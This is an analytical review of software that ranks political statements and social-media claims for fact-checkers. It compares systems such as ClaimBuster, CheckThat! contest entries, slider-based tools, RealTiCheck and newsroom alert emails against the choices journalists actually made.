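The 84% and 86% are approximate because the real scores are skewed. A normal curve would put only 2% or 3% of sentences above 0.5, but the true figure is 5.6%.

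They are also less impressive than they look, because the unchecked sentences include greetings, promises and insults. In ClaimBuster's labelled debates, about 65% of sentences contain no factual claim. If the primary debates were similar, consider a program that ranked every factual claim above every other sentence but ordered the claims at random. On average, a checked sentence would outscore all the sentences without claims and half of the rest, or about 83% of unchecked sentences. ClaimBuster's 84% is therefore weak evidence that its scores reflect what editors consider important.

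The last row of the table is the most relevant to someone reading the list. Even if all 224 of CNN's choices had scored above 0.5, at least 82% of the sentences with such scores would have been ones CNN did not check. In fact, the average CNN choice scored below 0.5. If the scores of CNN's choices were as spread out as those of the other sentences, only about 30% of CNN's choices would score above 0.5. They would make up about 5% of the sentences scoring that high, which is still five times their share of the debates as a whole.

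Reading further down the list would have turned up most of the checked claims. Graves's 2018 factsheet, *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, reports that in one of the 2016 primary debates, more than 70% of the claims that PolitiFact and CNN checked were in ClaimBuster's top fifth. This agrees well with the estimated gap of 1.4 standard deviations, which would put about 72% there. It is also higher than the 58% expected from the imaginary claim detector, so ClaimBuster probably detected something beyond the presence of a claim. But a debate had about 1,070 candidate sentences on average, of which CNN checked about 11, and someone would have had to read more than 200 sentences to find about eight of those 11.

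Hassan and colleagues also compared the topics of the high-scoring sentences with those of the claims CNN and PolitiFact checked. About half of the high-scoring sentences were about the economy, 14% about international affairs, 10% about immigration and 4% about crime, and the shares among the checked claims were similar. The exception was social issues, which made up about 9% of the checked claims but only 2% of the high-scoring sentences. This may be because candidates argue about the economy with figures, which ClaimBuster scores highly, and about social issues more often with statements about what somebody believes or once said.

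Matching topics are weaker evidence than matching sentences. Two lists can both be half about the economy and share no claims, and both will tend to follow whatever the candidates talked about most. The software that assigned topics also missed many, because it counted keywords and assigned a topic only when it found at least two. In a test on two debates, people had assigned topics to 83 high-scoring sentences. The software assigned topics to 57 of these and got six wrong.

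### One newsroom or any of nine

The general-election debates later in 2016 allow a better test, because nine outlets checked them. In *Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information* (2019), Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues took ClaimBuster's scores for the four debates and counted a sentence as a correct choice if any of the nine outlets had checked it. Vasileva and colleagues compared ClaimBuster with each outlet separately. Both teams also trained their own networks on three debates at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table gives average precision.

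| Whose choices count as correct | Share of sentences | Random order | ClaimBuster | The teams' own best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the nine outlets | 16% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| One outlet, averaged over the nine | 3.4% | 0.04 (estimate) | 0.09 | 0.14 |

ClaimBuster's average precision fell by more than two thirds when only one outlet's choices counted, although the sentences and the software were the same. In both rows it was about twice what a random order would give, so the drop comes mostly from having fewer correct answers to find. Among single outlets, average precision was likewise highest for PolitiFact (0.15) and NPR (0.14), which checked the most sentences, and lowest for *The Washington Post* (0.05), which checked the fewest.

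A fairer standard is how well another newsroom's list would have done. Such a list typically had about 46 sentences per debate, and about 24% of them would have been ones a given outlet had checked. For ClaimBuster's top 50 sentences in each debate, the average was 12%, about half the newsroom figure. Vasileva and colleagues' best network, which was trained on newsrooms' own choices, reached 16%, about two thirds of the newsroom figure.

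### The CheckThat! contests

The CheckThat! contests of 2018 and 2019 compared rankings with FactCheck.org's choices, the kind of comparison that Hassan and colleagues had avoided. In 2018, seven teams trained their systems on three debates and ranked the sentences of two other debates and five speeches. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best official entry had a mean average precision of 0.133, compared with 0.049 for a random order. The winning team, Prise de Fer, combined a neural network with hand-written rules for phrases such as "thank you". Its entry was the only official one to beat a simple program that looked only at short sequences of words, which scored 0.120.

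A team from Copenhagen did better with an unofficial run, which scored 0.181. The team's official entry was a more elaborate system that had performed best in its own tests, but it used information about a debate's structure, which the speeches didn't have.

The same team won in 2019 with 0.166. The team first trained its network on ClaimBuster's scores for other speeches and debates by Trump and Clinton, then on FactCheck.org's choices. It also trained the network to rank check-worthy sentences above others, rather than to classify each sentence separately, and without this step the score was 0.150. An unofficial run again scored highest, with 0.182.

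Kartal and colleagues published later results on both sets of data in 2020:

| Mean average precision against FactCheck.org | 2018 data | 2019 data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test sentences that are check-worthy | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Best official entry | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Best unofficial run | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ClaimBuster, as tested by Kartal and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Kartal and colleagues' own system | 0.25 | 0.18 |

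On the 2018 data, an average of 3.4 of the top ten sentences ranked by Kartal and colleagues' system were ones FactCheck.org had challenged, compared with 1.4 for the contest winner. On the 2019 data, the system averaged 2.1 and scored slightly below the best unofficial run. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose their final set of features after seeing how each combination performed on the test data.

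Small differences between these scores mean very little. In 2019, one team's official entry scored 0.160, and its unofficial run scored 0.022 higher, the best of that year's unofficial runs. The only change was training the network for 1,350 passes through the data instead of 1,500, according to the overview of that year's check-worthiness task by Atanasova, Nakov, Karadzhov and colleagues (2019). The gain was more than three times the gap between first and second place in the official ranking. The test set had only 110 check-worthy sentences, so moving a few of them up or down a list can change the score noticeably.

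The type of event mattered more than most design choices. The 2019 winner had an average precision of 0.250 on speeches but 0.054 on debates. The task's organisers were not sure why, but pointed out that check-worthy sentences were more common in the speeches (2.7% of sentences) than in the debates (1.0%). That would explain a difference of less than three to one, but the actual difference was nearly five to one. Debates may also be harder because speakers interrupt and answer each other, so more sentences depend on what someone else just said.

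### Why annotators' labels are easier to predict

ClaimBuster's top 500 sentences from earlier debates had an average precision of 0.90 against annotators' labels. ClaimBuster scored 0.20 and 0.13 against FactCheck.org's choices. Much of the difference arises because a smaller share of the sentences counted as check-worthy in the FactCheck.org comparisons. If a system flags half of the check-worthy sentences and 8% of the others, 66% of its flags would be correct in ClaimBuster's data, where 24% of sentences are check-worthy, but only 9% would be correct in the 2019 contest's data, where 1.6% are.

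Annotators work from roughly the same information as the software. They see a sentence, with a little context if they ask for it, and decide whether the public would care. A fact-checker also knows the speaker's record and the week's news, and can phone the campaign. FactCheck.org usually publishes nothing if the evidence supports the claim, so software that imitates its choices has to predict which claims will turn out to be wrong or misleading. The wording rarely shows this, because a politician can say unemployment fell to 4% in the same words whether or not it did.

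Editors' choices are even harder to predict because newsrooms can't cover every important claim. If a debate contains 60 claims of similar importance and a newsroom has time to check 15, even a perfect judge of importance who tried to guess those 15 would get about three quarters of them wrong.

The early contest entries also did worse because they had too few examples to learn from. ClaimBuster had learned from far more check-worthy sentences than the 2018 training data contained. Annotators had chosen those sentences, yet ClaimBuster predicted FactCheck.org's choices better than any 2018 entrant. The 2019 entrants had nearly five times as many examples as those in 2018, and the best of them beat ClaimBuster. More examples of a newsroom's own choices probably help, but they can't supply information that is missing from the transcript.

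### Where the lists differ

The disagreements fall into a few types. The examples below come from three systems, so they show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often.

| Type | Sentence | What the software did | What fact-checkers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short denial | "No, there wasn't check out a sex tape." (Trump) | Missed it without a count of negative words | At least one of nine outlets checked it |
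| Needs context | "They're doing it to try to influence the election for Donald Trump." (Clinton) | Missed it without information about the speaker and opponent | At least one of nine outlets checked it |
| Important because of the speaker | "I was against the war in Iraq." (Trump) | Missed it when trained only on *The Washington Post*'s choices | Eight outlets checked it, including the *Post* |
| Repeated claim | "We're up 400,000 jobs." (Kasich) | Ranked it first in a January 2016 debate | FactCheck.org challenged it in a March debate, but not in January |
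| Routine statistic | "We increased education funding by 37 percent." (O'Malley) | Ranked it first | FactCheck.org did not challenge it |

**Short denials** contain almost nothing that software can use to rank them. ClaimBuster's developers left sentences of fewer than five words out of its training data, so it was not trained on any example as short as Trump's "I did not", which five outlets checked. Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues counted words such as "not" and "never" in each sentence and its neighbours to detect denials. This raised the rank of the denial in the table, but it probably also helped raise "I never met Putin", which no outlet checked.

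That last suggestion seems reasonable. Whether a presidential candidate has met the Russian president is a factual question, and it arguably matters more than some of the claims the outlets did check. The outlets may have skipped it because they had already covered Trump's statements about Putin, or because one side's denial of a meeting is hard to disprove.

Disagreements over **claims that need context** are easier to attribute to the software. Nobody can judge Clinton's sentence in the table without knowing who "they" are. When Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues removed all the features that described context, average precision fell from 0.43 to 0.39. The share of correct sentences in the top five fell further, from 80% to 55%, but that is a difference of five sentences over four debates, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Graves adds that the systems of 2018 could pick out only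 simple declarative statements. They missed claims that a speaker implied or made within a complicated sentence, though people recognise these easily.

An ordinary remark can become a major claim because of who says it. Trump's sentence about Iraq closely resembles "I was Governor of Georgia for four years", one of the ClaimBuster team's examples of an *unimportant* claim. Both are short past-tense statements about the speaker's own history. Trump's mattered because he was running partly on his judgement and people disputed his account. In the primary debates, ClaimBuster gave high scores to fewer of Trump's sentences than of Clinton's, Sanders's or Cruz's. Yet FactCheck.org challenged his sentences disproportionately often in the data for the 2019 contest.

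Software can also rank a claim too high because it doesn't account for who is speaking. In a Republican debate in March 2016, the sentence that Kartal and colleagues' system ranked first came from the moderator, Jake Tapper, who said that, according to critics, trade deals had eliminated at least a million jobs in the United States. A newsroom checking the candidates would normally skip it, but a national audience heard the figure, so an editor could reasonably decide to check it and attribute it to the critics.

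**Repeated claims** show mistakes in the contest's labels as well as in the rankings. In the first presidential debate, Trump said "I did not support the war in Iraq" and, seven lines later, "I was against the war in Iraq". The contest data mark only the second as check-worthy, so a system that ranks both near the top loses points for the first. Kartal and colleagues suggest that opposing a war may imply some action while not supporting it does not, but few editors would treat these as separate claims. Listing both is still unhelpful to someone reading the rankings, because one article can cover both sentences and the repeat takes up a place without adding anything to check.

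The example from John Kasich, then governor of Ohio, is better evidence that a ranking can find something editors overlooked. The system ranked his jobs figure first among statements from the January debate, and FactCheck.org challenged the same words in March. The fact-checkers may have noticed the figure in January but lacked time to check it, or waited to see whether he would keep using it. Either way, the test counted the system's suggestion as a mistake, though it would have pointed them to a claim they later decided to examine.

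Routine statistics are the most common kind of unchecked claim in Kartal and colleagues' list of errors. For each of 14 debates, speeches and other appearances, they list the highest-ranked sentence that FactCheck.org had not challenged. In nine of the 14, the system had ranked that sentence first. Most of the sentences contain a figure, such as Trump's statement that the trade deficit in goods was nearly $800 billion. Kartal and colleagues accept that two or three are plainly the system's mistakes, including "Jobs, jobs, jobs", but they consider the other 11 to be factual claims, some of them arguably worth checking.

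An editor might answer that a correct trade figure makes a dull article, and that Martin O'Malley's record on school funding mattered little because he had hardly any support. The counter-argument is that voters use such figures to judge a candidate's record, and nobody knows a figure is correct until somebody checks it. Both arguments could be right about different sentences on the list.

### Whether the software or the editors missed something

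The nine outlets' choices can be used to estimate how many of ClaimBuster's apparent mistakes were reasonable suggestions. In each debate, the outlets between them checked about 5.5 of its top ten sentences, but any single outlet checked only about 1.4. About 8.6 of the ten would therefore count as mistakes when compared with one outlet's choices, but other outlets checked about 4.1 of those. By this estimate, nearly half of the apparent mistakes in the top ten were reasonable suggestions, as were about a third of those in the top 50.

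That leaves about 4.5 sentences in the top ten that none of the nine outlets checked. The software is more likely to have been wrong about these, since nine teams could have picked each one and none did. That isn't certain, because the teams were not fully independent. They were all following the same campaign and controversies, and could easily all have missed a claim outside those controversies. Some may also have looked into a statistic, found it correct and published nothing.

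Sentences that the software ranked too low are easier to judge. Vasileva and colleagues' network failed to predict that FactCheck.org would check Clinton's statement that Trump thought climate change was a Chinese hoax. Five other outlets also checked it, and all six are unlikely to have chosen badly, so the network was almost certainly wrong. It also missed "China should go into North Korea", which only NPR checked. That sentence is a recommendation rather than a factual claim, and most editors would probably have left it out too.

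Even a newsroom's own interests can be a poor guide to what it will check. Three outlets checked Trump's statement that Chicago had seen thousands of shootings since January 1. The network predicted that the *Chicago Tribune* would check it too, but the paper didn't. The published record doesn't show why. A local paper might have found the claim too familiar to need checking, or reporters who covered the shootings every week may have known that it was roughly right.

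None of these studies asked fact-checkers which of the ranked sentences they would pursue. An experiment could mix unchecked sentences from the top of the ranking with sentences the newsroom had checked and others chosen at random, then ask editors who had not covered the debate which ones they would pursue. If they often picked the unchecked high scorers, the published checks would be too strict a standard for judging the ranking. The editors should ideally come from the same newsroom, because outlets differ in what they cover.

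### Large language models

In 2025 or 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of LLM rankings with newsrooms' published checks. Hyben and colleagues' benchmark, Amatya and colleagues' test on the 2016 debates, and *WildClaims* all include LLMs, but none measures how high a model ranks the 1% or 2% of sentences that a newsroom checks.

Amatya and colleagues' experiment would be easy to extend to models trained on large amounts of web text, since the nine outlets' choices for the same debates are public, but the results would be hard to trust. The models' training data probably includes the fact-checks of those debates, so a model could give Trump's statement about Iraq a high score because it had memorized articles about it. A fair test would use debates held after the model's training ended, such as those from the 2026 midterm campaign for models released before it.

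LLMs ought to do better than the older systems on short denials and on sentences that need context, because they can process the whole exchange and usually have information about the speakers. They may also detect claims that a politician has made many times before. But they would have no information about how many claims a newsroom had time to check on a given evening, or which of several equally good ones its editors would pick.

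## Ranking by harm, likely falsity and other criteria

An editor who sees a claim scored 0.70 knows its place in the list but not why it is there. The claim could be a dull statistic that anyone can look up, or a vague but alarming rumour about a vaccine. An editor worried about harm would want the rumour first, and one who needs an article quickly might prefer the statistic, but neither can sort the list that way with a single score. Facebook's partners told Full Fact in 2020 that they did not understand how its queue combined user reports with popularity, so they found it hard to trust that Facebook's priorities matched their own.

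Priorities also change with the news. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2025) studied how 16 fact-checkers used a list they could re-sort by several criteria. One, from Britain, said that harm had mattered most at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, but that topic and public interest had mattered more during two months of checking claims about Israel and Gaza.

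### Four sliders or one

Seven of the 16 worked in the United States, three in India, two each in Nepal and South Africa, and one each in Australia and Britain. Fourteen were working journalists and two were researchers who had been fact-checkers. All of them had used software that monitors social media, so they may have been more comfortable with such tools than fact-checkers in general.

The test list held about 500 tweets from the COVID-19 data, in which annotators had answered several questions about each tweet. Liu and colleagues trained four classifiers, one each to predict whether a tweet was verifiable, likely to be false, likely to be harmful, or of interest to the public. Each was a logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features of the text and converts the total into a probability. On average the classifiers were right 70% to 75% of the time. Each criterion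 had a slider from 0 to 1, and moving a slider re-sorted the list immediately.

A second version of the list had a single check-worthiness slider. The classifier behind the slider was trained on the annotators' final answers about whether somebody should fact-check each tweet, and was right 71% of the time. Both versions also had a search box and let participants add their own filters.

Each participant used both versions, in random order and with different tweets. They first collected any claims that interested them, then wrote a filter and collected more. Finally, they picked the three claims they considered most check-worthy.

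| | Verifiable | Likely false | Likely harmful | Public interest | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, out of 5 | 4.44 | 4.63 | 4.81 | 4.50 | No |
| Ease of finding such claims, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.69 | 4.31 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Slider weight when choosing a claim | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.45 | No |
| Slider weight over the whole task | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.39 | Yes, as reported |

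Participants rated harm the most important criterion, but gave verifiability the highest weight when they chose claims. With only 16 participants, the differences in both rows could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that fact-checkers' choices differ from their stated priorities.

The low weight on public interest over the whole task is somewhat better supported, since it was weighted below each of the other three criteria in follow-up tests. But the overall test is doubtful. Liu and colleagues report a statistic of 6.16 and a p-value of 0.04. That p-value is right for comparing three criteria, but the test compared four, for which it would be about 0.10.

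Even if the difference is real, fact-checkers may still consider public interest important. Every tweet was about COVID-19, so most were probably of some interest to the public, and sorting by that criterion would have changed the order little. The sliders also started at 0.10, so a participant who never moved one was counted as giving that criterion a low weight.

Participants disagreed sharply on some points, which the averages don't show. When asked to rank the criteria in their own words, eight participants put verifiability first or joint first, and three put it last. Eight also put harm first or joint first.

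Likely falsity was the hardest criterion to spot, and its ratings were significantly lower than those for harm and public interest. This makes sense because wording rarely shows whether a claim is true, whereas a claim about a poisonous cure immediately sounds dangerous.

### Requirements first, then everything else

Liu and colleagues concluded that most participants applied the criteria in a three-level order:

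1. **Requirements** come first, and a claim that fails one goes no further.
2. **Important criteria that depend on the situation** decide among the claims that remain.
3. **Less important criteria** come in only if the others leave room for them.

Six participants said they would start with verifiable claims, and one of them called verifiability "non-negotiable". These participants usually weighed harm and public interest together next, partly because checking a harmful claim that interests hardly anyone could spread it. Three participants instead looked next for claims likely to be false, because their organisations partnered with social media platforms that prioritise false claims. The third level of priority included claims that somebody was just curious about, even if they might be mostly true.

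All three Indian participants put harm first. One said his team will counter a really harmful claim with other relevant opinions, even without a direct fact-check. Another thought harmful claims deserved attention before verifiable ones. Both Nepali participants also ranked verifiability last. Five people are too few to establish a regional pattern, but their answers show that a tool that discards all unverifiable claims would not suit every newsroom.

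The record of slider movements showed all three levels for eight participants and two levels for six. Of the remaining two, one never used the check-worthiness sliders, and the other used them in a way that did not match his account. A South African participant with a clear order started with the sliders for verifiability and likely falsity at 0.5, then moved them to 0.75 and 0.26 respectively. He said he saw no reason to turn verifiability down, and adjusted the others only when he was unhappy with the results.

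Sehat and colleagues, by contrast, had found that few fact-checkers could describe a systematic method. Both findings could be right, since people can follow an order without being able to explain it. But sliders prompt users to decide which criterion matters most, so the tool may have produced some of the order. Liu and colleagues assigned the levels by hand and drew on what participants had told them, so the slider records are not fully independent evidence.

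### Weighted sums against thresholds

The formula that sorted the list does not follow a three-level order. For each claim, the software multiplied every probability P by the weight W on its slider, squared the result and added up the squares:

score = W₁²P₁² + W₂²P₂² + …

Liu and colleagues squared the terms to make the list respond more strongly when someone moved a slider. In a plain sum, a small increase in W raises the score by P times that increase. With squares, it raises the score by 2WP² times the increase, which is larger only if W is above 1/(2P). For a claim with a probability of 0.8, the slider must be set above 0.625. For a claim with a probability below 0.5, the slider always has less effect than in a plain sum, a drawback that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

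A larger problem is that a high value on one criterion can make up for a very low value on another. The four claims below are invented, and both sliders are at 1.

| Claim | Verifiable | Harmful | Score | Place by score | Place with a verifiability minimum of 0.5, then by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1 | Dropped |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2 | 2 |
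| D | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 3 | Dropped |

Claim A comes first with a score of 0.1² + 1.0² = 1.01, and claim B comes last with 0.6² + 0.45² = 0.56. A fact-checker who requires verifiability would drop A, since evidence probably can't show whether it's true, and might well choose B.

Moving the sliders does not reliably fix the problem. Lowering the weight on harm to 0.66 puts B just ahead of A, but D still ranks above B until the weight falls to about 0.54. The weight on harm would have to be below 0.10 to guarantee that no claim with a verifiability of 0.49 outranks one with 0.50, and harm would then barely affect the ranking.

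In the last column, the software applies the requirement separately, as a minimum threshold. It drops every claim with a verifiability below 0.5 and sorts the rest by harm, so A stays off the list however harmful it looks. A newsroom that puts harm first could set the minimum on harm instead, which would keep A and D and drop the other two.

The threshold would hide claim D from fact-checkers, even though it may be the most useful of the four. Its verifiability of 0.48 is barely different from 0.52, especially when the classifier is wrong more than a quarter of the time. A minimum of 0.3 would still exclude A but keep D and rank it first. The software could also move excluded claims to a second list, which someone could look through when there is less work.

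The first version of Liu and colleagues' tool hid any claim that a classifier rejected. They changed it so that users could weigh the criteria against each other. A tool could do both, with minimum scores for the criteria a newsroom requires and weights for the others. Nobody seems to have tested that combination with fact-checkers.

Squaring also favours claims that score very high on one criterion over claims that score fairly high on several. With both sliders at 1, a claim with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 scores 0.98, slightly less than a claim with 1.0 and 0. Some participants wanted the opposite, and one suggested showing claims that ranked highly on several criteria at the very top, where they would be easier to review.

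### Filters in the fact-checkers' own words

The four built-in criteria left out others that fact-checkers use, including most of those in FABLE, so participants could describe a new criterion in plain language. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old LLM when the study came out, then judged whether each tweet fitted the description. Its probability of answering "yes" counted towards the score as the built-in criteria did, and had its own slider.

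Some participants wrote precise filters for subjects they knew well. An American who had often reported on the US database of suspected vaccine side effects asked for claims that mentioned it. Another wanted claims about deaths only if vaccine opponents had made them, which is hard to express as a keyword search.

Other participants wrote broad filters to find a starting point. The British participant's "likelihood to spread" filter looked for extreme claims likely to cause fear and panic. The LLM had only each tweet's text, so it could judge whether a tweet sounded likely to spread but not how far it had spread.

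No participant wrote a filter for whether someone had already checked a claim, whether checking it might spread it further, or how hard it would be to check. An LLM could hardly have determined the first two from a tweet alone.

Participants using the four-slider list made an average of 2.56 searches before they wrote a filter and 0.50 afterwards. The filter may have replaced some searches, as one participant said it did. But participants always wrote the filter after they had already searched the same tweets, so they had less reason to search again. Several found it hard to put their ideas into words for the LLM, which may be less of a problem with current models.

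### Whether four sliders led to better choices

The results from before participants wrote a filter give the simplest comparison of the two lists.

| Average per participant | One slider | Four sliders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider changes | 1.38 | 6.44 | Below 0.01 |
| Claims collected | 5.25 | 5.44 | 0.57 |
| Final picks found at this stage | 1.44 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
| Final picks as a share of claims collected | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

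The third row seems to show an advantage for four sliders, but Liu and colleagues mark the difference as significant in their table and call it insignificant in their text. Either way, participants had to pick three final claims from each list, so a higher number means only that they had found more of their picks before adding a filter, not that their picks were better.

Counting the different claims that participants picked gives no clear winner either. Before the filters, the 16 participants' final picks included 23 different claims with four sliders and 19 with one. Over the whole task, the counts were 31 with four sliders and 36 with one. A higher count is not necessarily better, because it may mean that participants agreed less.

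Participants liked having more control. They rated the four-slider list significantly higher on five of ten questions, including how well it helped them investigate several aspects of check-worthiness (4.62 out of 5, against 3.38) and search for a specific topic (4.56 against 3.44). Two said that the tools they used every day were like black boxes. But participants were not significantly more satisfied with the claims they found (4.19 against 3.75), and they did not rate the list significantly higher on how efficiently they could select the best ones (4.12 against 3.56).

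Researchers could test whether the sliders improve selection by asking editors to judge the final picks without knowing which list they came from. Liu and colleagues did not do this. Their study had 16 participants, and they treat the results as a source of ideas for larger tests.

### Predicting the reasons along with the score

Software can also show why a claim might deserve a check without asking the user to set any weights. Sundriyal, Akhtar and Chakraborty (2023), in *Leveraging Social Discourse to Measure Check-worthiness of Claims for Fact-checking*, built a system called CheckMate that predicts whether a claim is check-worthy together with six possible reasons:

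- It contains a factual claim that someone can verify.
- It seems to contain false information.
- It affects or interests the public.
- It could harm society.
- It needs a professional fact-checker.
- It needs the attention of a government body.

CheckMate learned from more than 5,900 claims in tweets, which annotators had labelled yes or no for each reason. It combines a fine-tuned language model with information about grammar, such as each word's part of speech. Sundriyal and colleagues report that it did significantly better than earlier check-worthiness systems.

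The annotators labelled each claim separately, since a tweet often contains several. One tweet says that COVID-19 permanently damages the lungs and immune system, that governments are lying about how severe it is, and that "the govt is being ignorant". The annotators considered the first two claims check-worthy but not the third. A single score for the whole tweet would not show a fact-checker which claims to check.

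An editor who cares most about harm could sort CheckMate's output by that reason alone. One of Liu and colleagues' participants wanted a similar display, so that he could see when the software rated a claim as very harmful but not very interesting to the public, and decide for himself whether those ratings were right.

Annotators agreed on these labels with an average kappa of 0.73, far above the 0.23 for check-worthiness in Kartal and Kutlu's study of Turkish tweets. The more specific questions may have helped, but the annotators had also labelled several practice batches, discussed ambiguous cases and revised the instructions before the final trial of 100 tweets. This preparation would have raised agreement on any question.

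The reasons also overlap with the answer they are meant to explain, since deciding that a claim needs a professional fact-checker is nearly the same as deciding that it is check-worthy. The reason "seems to contain false information" records an annotator's impression of a tweet, which can be wrong.

### Sorting by a provisional check

Looking for evidence before ranking a claim is a more direct way to estimate whether it is false. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had trouble predicting the ratings, but giving them selected evidence helped.

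RealTiCheck, which Arya and colleagues presented in November 2026, finds its own evidence on claims less than a day old. Sprawdzam To's *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article on a Polish fact-checking site, explains the steps. The program writes five questions about a claim, some meant to find evidence against it, and fetches the first ten search results for each question. It splits the articles into passages and assesses whether they support the claim. It then reports whether the sources support the claim, but does not label the claim true or false.

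The user sets what share of the relevant passages must support a claim for it to count as supported. If 6 of 20 passages do, the claim counts as supported at a threshold of 25% but not at 75%. A high threshold makes the "supported" label more reliable, but it also labels more well-founded claims "not supported".

Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 recent claims over six days. Two people judged each claim, and a third joined in if they disagreed, which happened with 47 of the 174. These are the published results for the "supported" answer:

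| Threshold | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the evidence | All 174 | Precision 0.88 |
| 25% of the evidence | All 174 | F1 0.83 |
| Not specified | The 127 on which the first two fact-checkers agreed | F1 0.87 |

The "not supported" answer was much less reliable. Sprawdzam To reports that, at one setting, the fact-checkers agreed with 84% of the "supported" answers but disagreed with about 70% of the "not supported" ones.

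The fact-checkers found support for 84% of the claims in one group and about 70% in the other, so if the two groups cover all 174 claims, the overall share of supported claims must lie between those figures. A program that always answered "supported" would then have had an F1 between 0.82 and 0.91. RealTiCheck's F1 of 0.83 at the 25% threshold is at best slightly better than that, and may be worse. Its precision of 0.88 at the 75% threshold is more encouraging because it is above 84%, the highest the overall share could be.

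If a newsroom ranked the "not supported" claims first to catch falsehoods, about 30% of them would actually lack support, compared with 16% to 30% of all the claims. The top of the list would therefore contain somewhere between the same number of unsupported claims as a random selection and about twice as many.

When a story is only a few hours old, a lack of evidence is a weak sign that a claim is false. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a report that a bridge has closed, which the authorities confirm an hour later. No search tool could have found the confirmation before then. Partial evidence can make a claim look better supported than it is. For example, an article may confirm that a protest took place but not how many people attended, and the program counts it as support for a claim about the number.

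Moving strongly supported claims *down* the list would be safer, and it fits Arya's stated aim of freeing fact-checkers for harder cases. At the 75% threshold, fact-checkers would judge about 12 in every 100 claims moved down to lack support. They could also miss claims that are accurate but misleading, which they often want to examine.

The study compares the program's verdicts with the fact-checkers'. It does not show which of the 174 claims a newsroom would have chosen to check, or whether sorting them by the program's answers would have led to better choices.

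### If software checks everything

If an automatic check costs almost nothing, a newsroom might stop ranking claims beforehand and check them all. Mike Caulfield's argument in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) leads in that direction, though he does not go quite that far. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, collected 82 photos circulating on X and had an AI agent investigate them overnight. By morning it had nearly finished. He predicts that by the middle of 2027, every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automatic process that handles claims in batches.

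In one of Caulfield's impressive examples, the agent checked an image that supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. It noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that this edition did not reach North American shops until June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. Many of the other checks relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. Caulfield considers this normal, since much of the work is finding and reusing old explanations.

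He reviewed the results himself but gives no error rate, and he says the agent's work still needs human validation. If validating one check took ten minutes, the 82 photos would take nearly 14 hours. In 2021, Full Fact collected 100,000 sentences a day from British media. If an agent drafted checks for 1% of them, validating those checks at the same speed would take about 20 people working full time.

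Somebody would therefore still have to decide which drafts to validate first. They could at least rank the drafts with more information than a sentence provides, because the agent would already have found evidence, earlier checks and perhaps the original source. A draft with strong evidence against a harmful claim could go ahead of one that confirmed a harmless statistic.

People would also still choose what material the agent can access. Caulfield's 82 photos came from one platform, and an agent that searches only public posts would miss rumours in private messages. People would also still decide which checks to publish. To avoid spreading an obscure rumour, a newsroom might reasonably keep the agent's check in its files and publish it only if the rumour becomes widely shared.

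## How fact-checking organisations use ranking tools

Fact-checkers could use ClaimBuster for free long before anyone sent them its results. The developers offered a public website, an interface that let other programs request scores, an app for the office messaging service Slack and a Twitter account that posted high-scoring tweets. During a Republican presidential debate in October 2015, the account picked claims out of the live transcript while PolitiFact was asking its followers to suggest some. But *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) reports that no fact-checkers made the tool part of their routine. In 2015, a writer for First Draft, a site for journalists, had doubted that newsrooms would pay for a list of claims, because an editor would still have to find someone to check them.

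### Duke University's daily alerts

The Reporters' Lab at Duke University, where Adair and Stencel worked, still thought ClaimBuster could save fact-checkers time. In January 2018 the lab began emailing them the sentences that ClaimBuster scored highest. These Tech & Check Alerts went to journalists at PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and the Associated Press, among others. During that year's midterm campaign, each daily email listed 25 statements from the previous day's CNN transcripts and 25 from the Twitter accounts of selected candidates and state parties. Recipients could not re-sort the list.

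Adair and colleagues traced 11 fact-checks published between January and August 2018 to the alerts, six of them from the first several weeks. At 50 statements a day, the emails would have listed around 10,000 in that time, so roughly one in a thousand led to a fact-check. The count may miss articles in which an alert played a smaller part.

Some journalists read the emails closely at first. Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* reported faults in four of them, on average within 15 minutes, but he stopped checking the emails every day as the campaign got busier. Angie Drobnic Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, tended not to open them when she was busy, and Eugene Kiely, the director of FactCheck.org, read them most closely when work was slow. The journalists therefore paid the least attention to the emails at busy times, when politicians were probably making the most claims.

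On a typical day, readers had to go through about 45 other statements to find the few that stood out. Many of the unwanted statements came from people these outlets would never check. The lab's software could not reliably remove statements by CNN's own journalists, because the transcripts contained errors and the network's staff lists were out of date. It also let through pundits, whom FactCheck.org ignores. Kessler found the tweets too local. ClaimBuster may have scored many of these sentences sensibly, but better scores would not have helped much, because a national outlet has little reason to check a candidate for a state legislature, however check-worthy the sentence.

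In September 2018 the lab tried a different approach with reporters at *The News & Observer* in North Carolina. Each day a journalist at the lab read ClaimBuster's top 50 claims from the state's politicians, deleted the irrelevant ones and sometimes added claims that students had found. She sent the reporters a short list with a note on why each claim might be worth checking. One October morning she sent two tweets by a state candidate about proposed constitutional amendments, and a reporter chose both the same day.

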